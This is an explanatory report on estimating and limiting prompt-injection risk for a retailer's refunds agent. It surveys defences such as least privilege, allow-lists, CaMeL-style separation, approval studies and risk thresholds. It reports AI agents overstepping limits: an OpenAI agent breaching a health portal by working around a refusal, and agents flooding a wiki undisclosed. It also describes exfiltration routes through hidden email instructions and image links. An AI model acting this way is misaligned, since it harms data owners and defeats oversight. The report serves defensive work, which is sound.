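After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and it found the breach only because of that review. It attributed the month's delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's systems never raised an alarm, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation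 would examine why.

The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a newer government site. That deals with one weak website but doesn't change agents' tendency to work around a refusal, which is close to the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Demonstrations, thefts and surveys

These cases look alike in a headline, but they support very different entries in a loss column.

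| Case | Who did it | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | None known |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Researchers | None reported |
| Bunq's assistant, 2026 | A security company helping the bank | None |
| Grok's wallet at Bankr, May 2026 | A thief | About $200,000, of which 80% came back |
| Bankr's 14 wallets, May 2026 | Thieves | At least $170,000 |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An agent with no attacker | No sum reported |

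Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but how often they appear depends on the pace of research and sometimes on marketing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Pell can conclude from this that agents are still vulnerable, but not that criminals attacked four companies that month.

Some well-known cases don't belong in the table. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how the security firm Codewall gained access to a database with 46.5 million chat messages. Codewall's agent was the attacker, and it exploited an SQL injection flaw, so counting the case as an "AI agent incident" would give Pell no information about prompt injection.

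Surveys of executives have a similar problem, because an executive who reports "an AI security incident" may mean a theft, a blocked attack or an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot. Companies that have had incidents may also be more willing to answer. Even an honest survey measures only how many executives remember something they would call an incident, and it rarely produces an audited loss figure.

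That leaves two thefts with a dollar figure, both from the cryptocurrency service Bankr. Pell shouldn't use their $185,000 average to estimate her own losses, because Bankr's depended on what was in the wallets. The cost of a successful attack on her refunds agent would depend on how much it can pay out and which records it can read, so she can make a much better estimate from those permissions.

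### Six quiet months

Six months of using an agent without a known incident is often very weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because many successful attacks would leave no trace that the company could recognise.

In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent send private data from the user's mailbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the theft might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or company. There is no evidence that criminals used the flaw before OpenAI fixed it, but the victims' logs could not have shown whether they did.

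If instructions injected into an email caused the agent to pay an undeserved refund, the payment would look like any other refund in the retailer's accounts. To recognise it as the result of an attack, someone would need the email, a record of the agent's tool calls and a reason to compare them.

Companies that do notice an incident may not disclose it. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A company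 that deploys agents has even less reason to disclose an embarrassing loss that nobody outside the company has noticed.

A record without known losses is even less reassuring when the agent's workload grows. Suppose the refunds agent handled 2,000 emails in its first six months without a known loss. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15% of emails. If the retailer lets the agent handle 40,000 emails in the next year, that rate would mean 60 losses. If staff would have noticed only half of the losses in the first six months, the upper limit doubles to 120.

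This calculation also assumes that the second year's emails will be like the first year's. They probably won't be, because an agent that handles more money is a better target, and attackers who have succeeded once tend to try again.

### What insurers and regulators count

Insurers and regulators hear about losses that never reach the press, so they could in principle make better estimates than press reports allow. An insurer has to establish how much a customer lost before it pays, and it knows how many customers made no claim.

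Cyber insurers usually sort their published claims by the type of loss, such as ransomware or payment fraud. If a prompt injection made an agent pay a refund to a thief, the loss would probably count as payment fraud, along with invoices that human clerks paid by mistake. European law generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to regulators within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so breaches the company never notices go unreported. A false refund may not involve a breach of personal data anyway.

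Public incident databases are easier to consult, but their entries need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats SearchLeak as a case in which data theft directly caused harm, whereas The Next Web describes only what an attacker could have done. A count of losses based on such entries would include some attacks that were only demonstrated.

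Pell could instead ask her own insurer how many claims it has paid in which an agent took the harmful action, and how many of its customers use agents for similar work. She needs both answers because three claims would be alarming among 50 such customers but not among 50,000.

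## Which controls limit the harm while the flaw remains?

David C advises assuming that an attacker can take control of the agent. If Ruth Pell follows this advice, she has to limit what the agent can do once that happens. He prefers to do this with *deterministic* safeguards, which are rules that ordinary software enforces the same way every time, however persuasive the email is.

### Lowering the odds or capping the loss

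Most safeguards change one of two terms in the formula for expected annual loss. A filter that screens emails for injections lowers the share of attacks that succeed. A payment program that refuses large refunds lowers the cost of each success.

Suppose the retailer receives 50 injected emails a year, 2% of them work, and each success costs $5,000. The expected annual loss is $5,000. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks that would have worked cuts this to $500, and so does a limit of $500 on each refund. But an attacker may find a wording that the filter misses. If he sends it 50 times and it always works, the retailer loses $250,000 with the filter and $25,000 with the limit. A limit on total daily refunds would reduce the loss further.

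Filters can also get in the way of ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test of a filter called PIGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed set, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the researchers generated new attacks to get around the filter, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved with no filter.

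OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), similarly separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that flags doubtful actions. It recommends never relying on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. It also suggests asking what an agent's *maximum completed effect* is, meaning the most serious outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision is required. Pell can work this out from the agent's permissions, without knowing how often attacks succeed.

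### Taking access away

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent's task changes with every email, so its access should change too. David C recommends that while a model processes someone's content, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista.

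Under this rule, the refunds agent could see only the orders of the customer whose email it was reading, and do only what that customer could do on the website. An attacker who took control of the agent would gain access only to their own orders. Because email addresses are easy to forge, the retailer would have to require a login before the agent looked anything up. The agent also couldn't help someone return a gift that a friend had ordered.

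Least privilege can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the agent needs for its job. For example, an agent that is allowed to issue refunds can be tricked into issuing a wrong one. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests a least-privilege system, reports that the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's legitimate task in 14 cases, or 78% of the group it analysed.

Permitted actions can also add up to something nobody authorised, the subject of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that pays invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract.

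An *allow-list* names the tools an agent may use or the recipients it may write to, and ordinary software blocks everything else. The refunds agent might have tools only for looking up an order, refunding the original card and replying to the sender. An injection that tells it to email the customer list to another address would then fail. The retailer would have to extend the list whenever the agent legitimately needed to do something new.

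Each website on the list of permitted sites needs checking, because an attacker may be able to send data out through a service where anyone can open an account and receive it. Willison (2026) describes attacks on an Anthropic agent and a Google agent whose built-in lists each included such a service, so researchers could get files out through a permitted address.

*Network isolation* puts the agent's programs in a sandbox that blocks some or all connections to the internet, so that an injected command can't upload files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox restricts only the programs running inside it. If the email tool runs outside, the agent can still send the files by email.

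In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The setting restricts outgoing requests but doesn't keep injections out of the pages and files that ChatGPT reads, so an attacker can still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of it because no AI system decides which requests to block. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says it reduces functionality.

### At most two out of three

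Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write to it and tell it to send him the data. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, and Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

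The trifecta is about stolen data, but the refunds agent could also lose money without revealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by broadening two of the three abilities. It counts access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and making changes as well as communicating. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, but the refunds agent has all three.

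| Property | In the refunds agent | How to remove it | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes untrustworthy input | Reads emails from anyone | Replace emails with a form that has an order number and a list of reasons | Customers can't explain an unusual problem |
| Can reach sensitive systems or private data | Looks up orders | Let it answer only from the public returns policy | It can't deal with any particular order |
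| Changes something or communicates outside | Pays refunds and sends replies | Let it draft both for a clerk to approve | A clerk handles every case |

Meta says an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. It also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or milder results of an injection, such as a false answer.

The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it doesn't cover amounts. An agent that can refund $5 and one that can refund $50,000 have the same three properties. Pell therefore also needs limits on the payments.

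### Keeping the planner away from the emails

Some designs let an agent keep its tools but prevent untrusted text from controlling how it uses them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

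| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
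| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

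Each pattern prevents the agent from doing some kinds of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses the "code, then execute" pattern. For the refunds inbox it would work roughly like this:

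1. The planning model sees the retailer's instructions but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the order, checks whether the return is within 30 days, refunds the original card if so, and sends a reply.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the order number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those values against the retailer's policies. One policy might forbid putting another customer's data in the reply.

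Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step. A customer could still lie to the agent about an order, as he could to a clerk. But he couldn't make the agent email the customer list, because no step in the program does that.

CaMeL has blocked nearly every attack in published tests, but it also prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in a run on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as without a defence. *Kairos* (2026) also finds that agents using CaMeL complete fewer than half of ordinary tasks.

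These three papers present rival systems, so their authors had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, call the loss from using it comparatively modest. They tested their own extension of it with five models, and the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models. Pell could expect better than 30% on a routine job like refunds, where the steps hardly vary, but she would have to measure it.

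The policies in step 4 matter as much as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes tests in which CaMeL ran without them, and in one category 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The paper also explains a successful injection in CaMeL's original evaluation. The user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, and those instructions included making a payment. Separation doesn't help when the user lets a document's contents determine what the agent does.

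The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database that contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted data through a separate channel. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and 0.0% with the new channel.

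Agents that read a screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design needed extra tokens equal to 1.88 times the unprotected agent's total. Attackers could still mislead the agent with fake cookie banners, because the design locks the plan but the agent has to look at the page to carry it out.

### People who approve without checking

When no rule can settle whether an action is safe, companies usually ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command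 came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But the result is consistent with its records of real use, in which users approve 97% of requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

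Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding human review would hardly have improved this, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent tests. Because auto mode relies on a model's judgement, it makes harm less likely but doesn't limit how severe it can be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

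People without a software background also approve too many agent actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately.

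Part of the trouble with approval requests is how little they tell the people who must decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show little more than a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

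People seem to pay more attention to rarer and more meaningful questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, though the difference may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Pell could reserve human approval for a small share of refunds, such as those above $200. The clerk should see the order, the amount, the card and the customer's earlier refunds. Ordinary software should take these details from the retailer's database, because an agent under an attacker's control could write a misleading summary. The software should also pay exactly the refund the clerk approved, so the agent can't change it afterwards.

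### Logs and undo

Logs can help shorten an attack, though they don't prevent it. OpenAI's guide recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, each tool call and its destination, any approvals, and what changed as a result. David C says attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. But full logs of customers' emails contain personal data, so the retailer would have to protect them and limit how long it keeps them.

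Staff also have to be able to act on the warning. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. If staff only stop the refunds agent, another service may still hold a valid access token that the agent obtained earlier, and if they only revoke the token, work already under way may continue.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works well for database records but badly for anything that has left the company, such as a stolen customer list. Databases can also group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect only once confirmed. *Kairos* applies a similar idea to agents. On AgentDyn, a demanding set of tasks, it let 1.7% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% without protection. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection.

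The retailer could get much of the same benefit by waiting a day to pay each refund. If 40 similar refunds arrived in an afternoon, staff could cancel them before any were paid. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money.

### One agent, scored control by control

To choose between these controls, Pell needs to know which ones would limit the harm her agent could cause. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to an invented but realistic case. A developer runs an online booking business alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It can run commands on his computer, browse the web, query the live customer database, and read and answer customers' emails. He instructs it through the messaging app Telegram.

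The method has five steps:

1. List what the business could lose, and rate the impact of each loss as low, moderate or high (1, 2 or 3).
2. For each loss, list the objectives an attacker must achieve, and the possible routes to each objective. The result is an *attack tree*.
3. Rate the likelihood of each route from 1 to 3, given the attacker's skill and the controls in place.
4. Give each objective the rating of its likeliest route, because an attacker will take the easiest one. Then give the whole scenario the rating of its least likely objective, because all of them must succeed.
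5. Multiply this likelihood by the impact.

In symbols:

scenario likelihood = minimum over objectives (maximum over routes)

risk = scenario likelihood × impact

In the main scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email, hoping to steal other customers' data. He must take control of the agent and then get the data out. The likelihood of taking control is 3 whatever the developer does, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. The impact is also 3, so the overall risk depends on the routes for getting data out. In this table, a "closed" route has a low likelihood but is still possible.

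| Route out | Default | Network sandbox | Sandbox, recipient allow-list and output cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by a command on the computer | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Email to the attacker | Open | Open | Closed |
| Image link in a Telegram message, which the app loads automatically | Open | Open | Closed |
| Ordinary link in a Telegram message, which someone must click | Partly open | Partly open | Closed |
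| Likelihood of getting the data out | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Risk | min(3, 3) × 3 = 9 | min(3, 3) × 3 = 9 | min(3, 1) × 3 = 3 |

The sandbox closes one route but leaves the risk score at 9, because the email tool and Telegram run outside it. The allow-list restricts who can receive email, and output cleaning removes or rewrites links that contain encoded data. Closing all the routes lowers the score to 3, although the agent is still just as easy to take over.

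Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too, so customers receive false notices and the payment system tries to refund them. This mistake rates 2 and the agent's ability to carry it out rates 3, so the likelihood is 2 and the risk is 6. Giving the agent a read-only database account lowers its ability to do the damage to 1 and the risk to 3. A network sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent needs the database connection for its work.

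### How far to trust the scores

The ratings in *MATRA* are expert judgements, not measured rates, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that losses fall by two-thirds. Small choices can change the scores. In the booking example, the impact of accidental damage to the database was rated moderate and that of deliberate damage high. The method uses the highest rating from any cause, which gave scores of 6 and 3. With the moderate rating, they would have been 4 and 2.

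Taking the maximum also ignores how many routes are open. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), but the method gives only 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist, and they recommend also looking at the full set of routes. They have applied the method to only one agent, not yet to several agents that pass work to each other.

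An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker. This route is easy to miss because emailing the user looks harmless, and an allow-list with only the user's address on it would permit it.

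The hardest problem is that a control may remove access the agent needs. The read-only account prevents the mistaken cancellations, but also the correct ones the developer wanted. The recipient allow-list has a similar problem, since the attacker in the scenario is a customer and the agent's job includes answering customers. If the list lets the agent reply to him, the agent can send him the stolen records. The developer could prevent this by letting the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering.

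Pell can apply the same restriction to her agent, set fixed refund limits, and allow refunds only to the original card. To serve its purpose, the agent must still read strangers' emails and pay some of the senders, so she has to decide how much it may pay out before a person reviews the payments.

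## In what forms can a risk threshold be stated?

Ruth Pell can cap the refunds agent's payouts, but she still has to decide how high to set the cap and what result would make her switch the agent off. A company can state such a threshold in at least six forms, and the same agent may pass one and fail another.

| Form | What a company might write | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cell in a likelihood-impact matrix | "No agent may run with a risk in a red cell." | Experts' ratings of likelihood and impact |
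| Maximum attack success rate | "Attacks may succeed in at most 1% of test scenarios." | The results of a specified test |
| Maximum expected annual loss | "The agent may cost us at most $10,000 a year on average." | Attacks per year, the share that succeed, and the cost of each |
| Loss exceedance limit | "The chance of losing over $100,000 in a year must stay below 1%." | The same three figures, how much each could vary, and whether losses come together |
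| Cap on the worst harm | "A fully hijacked agent must not be able to cost us over $20,000." | The agent's permissions, and how soon someone would stop it |
| Budget for a task | "The agent may send three emails and spend $200 per task." | The user's own limits, or records of normal tasks |

### A cell in a matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Experts rate a risk on both scales, and the cell where the ratings meet gives its overall level. A company can attach a rule to a cell. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, staff must avoid any risk that rates high on both scales and could cost more than $500,000.

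The main problem is that each cell covers a wide range. Suppose a company rates a likelihood of 10% to 50% as moderate and anything under 10% as low, and rates a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 as moderate.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Cell (likelihood, impact) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $11,000 | Moderate, moderate | $1,210 |
| B | 49% | $99,000 | Moderate, moderate | $48,510 |
| C | 9% | $99,000 | Low, moderate | $8,910 |

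The matrix puts A and B in the same cell, although B's exposure is 40 times as large, and rates C lower than A, although C's exposure is seven times as large. Louis Anthony Cox made both objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He also showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a pattern common in security.

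The likelihood scale also does little to distinguish between agents. Khoo et al. and Van hamme et al. both gave prompt injection the top likelihood rating in their examples, so agents rated this way could differ only in their impact rating.

Risk matrices are still useful for deciding which of fifty agents to examine first, and for harms that nobody can put a sensible monetary value on. Quinn and colleagues recommend ratings for an initial assessment and for intangible effects, but prefer numbers where there is enough data to support them.

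### A maximum attack success rate

This threshold sets a limit on one fraction:

successful attacks ÷ attacks tried ≤ limit

A company can check it before the agent goes live and again after every model update. But the limit doesn't take account of how many attacks will arrive or what each would cost. To connect it to money, the company has to work backwards from the loss it tolerates:

highest acceptable rate = tolerated annual loss ÷ (attacks per year × average cost of a success)

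A company that tolerates expected losses of $10,000 a year, faces 50 attacks a year and loses $500 to each successful one could accept an attack success rate of 40%. If it faced 5,000 attacks a year and lost $5,000 to each successful one, it could accept a rate of only 0.04%.

A team that has to meet the limit can also choose a weaker test attacker. The threshold therefore needs to specify who attacks, how many attempts they get and which safeguards are on. Once those details are fixed, the threshold works well for detecting when an update has made Pell's agent easier to hijack. She still needs another threshold to decide whether the agent was safe enough before the update.

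### A maximum expected annual loss

The best-known method for estimating expected annual loss is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), whose open version comes from The Open Group, an industry standards body. Like the formula for Pell's register, FAIR separates how often someone tries from how often they succeed.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) does a similar calculation for a health database with 12,000 records. Analysts put the chance that a known criminal group targets it at 70%, and the chance that such an attack succeeds at 30%, or 21% overall. The loss would be $1.3 million if the group destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000. These figures exclude lawsuits and lost customers.

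Such a range can easily be too narrow. In another of NIST's examples, experts estimate a 50% to 70% chance of an attack on a payroll system and a loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST gives the exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, which uses the range for the loss but fixes the chance at 60%. Using both ranges gives $850,000 to $1.68 million.

For the refunds agent, uncertainty about the number of attacks is enough to change the formula's result by a factor of more than 100. A critic could reasonably say the formula only makes a guess look like a measurement. NIST warns that analysis without supporting data amounts to "little more than a guess".

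But even a wide range can be enough to decide whether to accept a risk. The company can accept it if the whole range is below the limit, and can't if the whole range is above it. If the limit falls inside the range, analysts can find out which input matters most and focus on it. NIST also recommends training people to estimate better, for example by asking whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies within their range.

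It also suggests comparing forecasts with what happened, which is harder to do for agents. NIST's imaginary global retailer tolerates website outages of up to four hours for up to 5% of its customers. In one year it logged four outages, the longest lasting three hours and the widest affecting 4.5% of customers, so it stayed within its limit. A limit on losses from hijacked agents is harder to check because many of those losses look like ordinary refunds.

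Quinn and colleagues encourage companies to express risk in money wherever feasible. About twenty people from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the FAIR method of doing this, commented on their report, so the recommendation isn't entirely independent support for FAIR. The main argument for using money is that an agent's owner can compare the expected loss with what the agent saves.

### A limit on very bad years

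An average can't distinguish a small loss every month from a ruinous one every century. A loss exceedance limit can:

chance that the year's loss exceeds *x* ≤ *q*

Analysts usually estimate this chance by simulation:

1. They choose a range for the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the cost of each success.
2. A computer draws random values from those ranges and adds up the losses for one imaginary year.
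3. It repeats this, perhaps several hundred thousand times.
4. For each sum of money, it counts the share of imaginary years with a larger loss.

Plotting these shares gives a loss exceedance curve. Quinn and colleagues show one for an organisation with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. A company can cap the chance of loss at several points on the curve, such as 10% for losses over $50,000 and 1% for losses over $500,000.

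The retailer's twenty imaginary agents show why this helps, since their expected annual loss is the same whether they fail separately or together. If the board allows at most a 0.1% chance of losing over $1 million, the agents easily meet that limit when they fail independently, but not when one attack works on all of them, because the chance of losing $2 million is then 1%.

A simulated loss curve is least reliable for the rarest losses, which matter most, because nobody has data on them. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 years without a loss above the limit to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance of one is under 1%. The simulation also includes only the kinds of attack that analysts thought of. Analysts can reply that they have to write down their assumptions, so the board can ask how the curve would change if all the agents failed on the same day.

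### A cap on the worst harm

A company can also leave likelihood out and ask what a fully hijacked agent could do:

worst loss = (most it can pay out per day × days until someone stops it) + cost of losing everything it can read + cost of repairing everything it can change

This is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" expressed in money. Most of the data come from the agent's permissions, which the deployer controls and can look up.

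But the number of days is an estimate, and people tend to guess too low. Services Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. A $1,000 daily limit that nobody was watching would have allowed losses of up to $84,000. The cap is more reliable if the agent's permission to pay expires automatically, so that the agent can pay no more than a fixed total until a person renews the permission.

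A cap on each incident doesn't limit the number of incidents, so the company also needs a cap on the annual total. Some harms, such as leaked medical records, are difficult to cap in money because the company can't undo them. It can only limit how many records the agent can reach.

The opposite complaint is that a cap ignores how rarely the worst case happens. An agent that attackers hijack once a century has to meet the same limit as one they hijack every week, so the company may give up useful work to prevent something that would never have happened. This is a drawback, but staff will notice work the agent can't do and can ask for a higher cap. If the company relied on an estimate of likelihood instead and the estimate was too low, it might not find out until it had lost the money.

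### A budget for each task

A budget adds up risk as the agent works:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *B*

Each *r* is the risk of one action, and *B* is the most risk the agent may accumulate. This limit catches harm that builds up from individually permitted actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the service offline.

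Du and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON proposed that decisions about who may see information should explicitly include an acceptable level of risk. Du and colleagues say few organisations adopted the proposal, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for human users.

RATION, which they released in October, applies the idea to agents. It works like this:

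1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as scheduling meetings.
2. For each category, software looks at past runs without attacks. It counts the tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens used.
3. It sets a limit on each count at the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of those runs stayed within. It also lists the tools the category normally needs.
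4. When a new request arrives, a language model picks the category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a single permitted recipient.
5. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break the user's limits or use an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed one of the counts, the software holds it and tells the agent to reconsider.
6. After each such intervention, the software raises that limit to 1.5 times its previous value.

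Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks, of which DTap was the hardest.

| Benchmark | Attack success without RATION | With RATION | Tasks completed under attack without RATION | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

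Only one of 13 rival defences had a lower attack success rate on DTap, and agents using it completed 27.3% of their tasks. All eleven authors list Perplexity, which sells an AI browser, as an employer, and outsiders have not yet confirmed the results.

Most of the improvement came from rules that don't depend on past behaviour. In the telecom part of DTap, enforcing the user's stated limits cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%. The list of permitted tools cut it to 6.4%, and the behavioural limits made no further difference. On AgentDyn, the behavioural limits cut attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack. Setting these limits at the 80th percentile or the highest recorded count, instead of the 95th percentile, changed attack success by less than one percentage point, so the experiment is little help to a company deciding where to set them.

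The behavioural limits also rise by half with each intervention, so they slow the agent but don't cap its calls. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and about 152 after five interventions. The agent decides whether to go ahead, and an attacker may control the agent. However, an attack that told the agent to repeat any call the software held succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

More fundamentally, a limit based on normal behaviour doesn't measure harm. A $5 transfer and a $50,000 transfer each count as one call. In one test, an attacker rewrote the description of a billing tool, and the agent told a customer that he owed $80.00 instead of $75.89. The agent had made an ordinary call with the correct customer number, so RATION did not block it. Attackers who adapted to RATION in this way raised their success rate in the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Restoring the original tool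 descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%.

Unusual behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. With a limit at the 95th percentile, about one ordinary run in twenty will exceed it. For an agent that handles 50,000 emails a year, that means about 2,500 interventions. These are little trouble if the agent only has to reconsider, but tiresome if a clerk has to approve each one. Moving the limit to the 99th percentile would reduce the number to about 500.

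The method can also help when there is no attacker. In 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, an unprotected agent acted unsafely in ten, for example by probing pages it had no instructions to visit, while an agent with RATION acted unsafely in none. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a true rate of one in five with RATION, but the result is encouraging because most defences against injection don't address this problem.

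A deployer could make a budget more useful by counting things that matter to the business, such as dollars refunded or customer records opened. Du and colleagues expect users to add such measures for their own fields.

### How safety regulators divide risk

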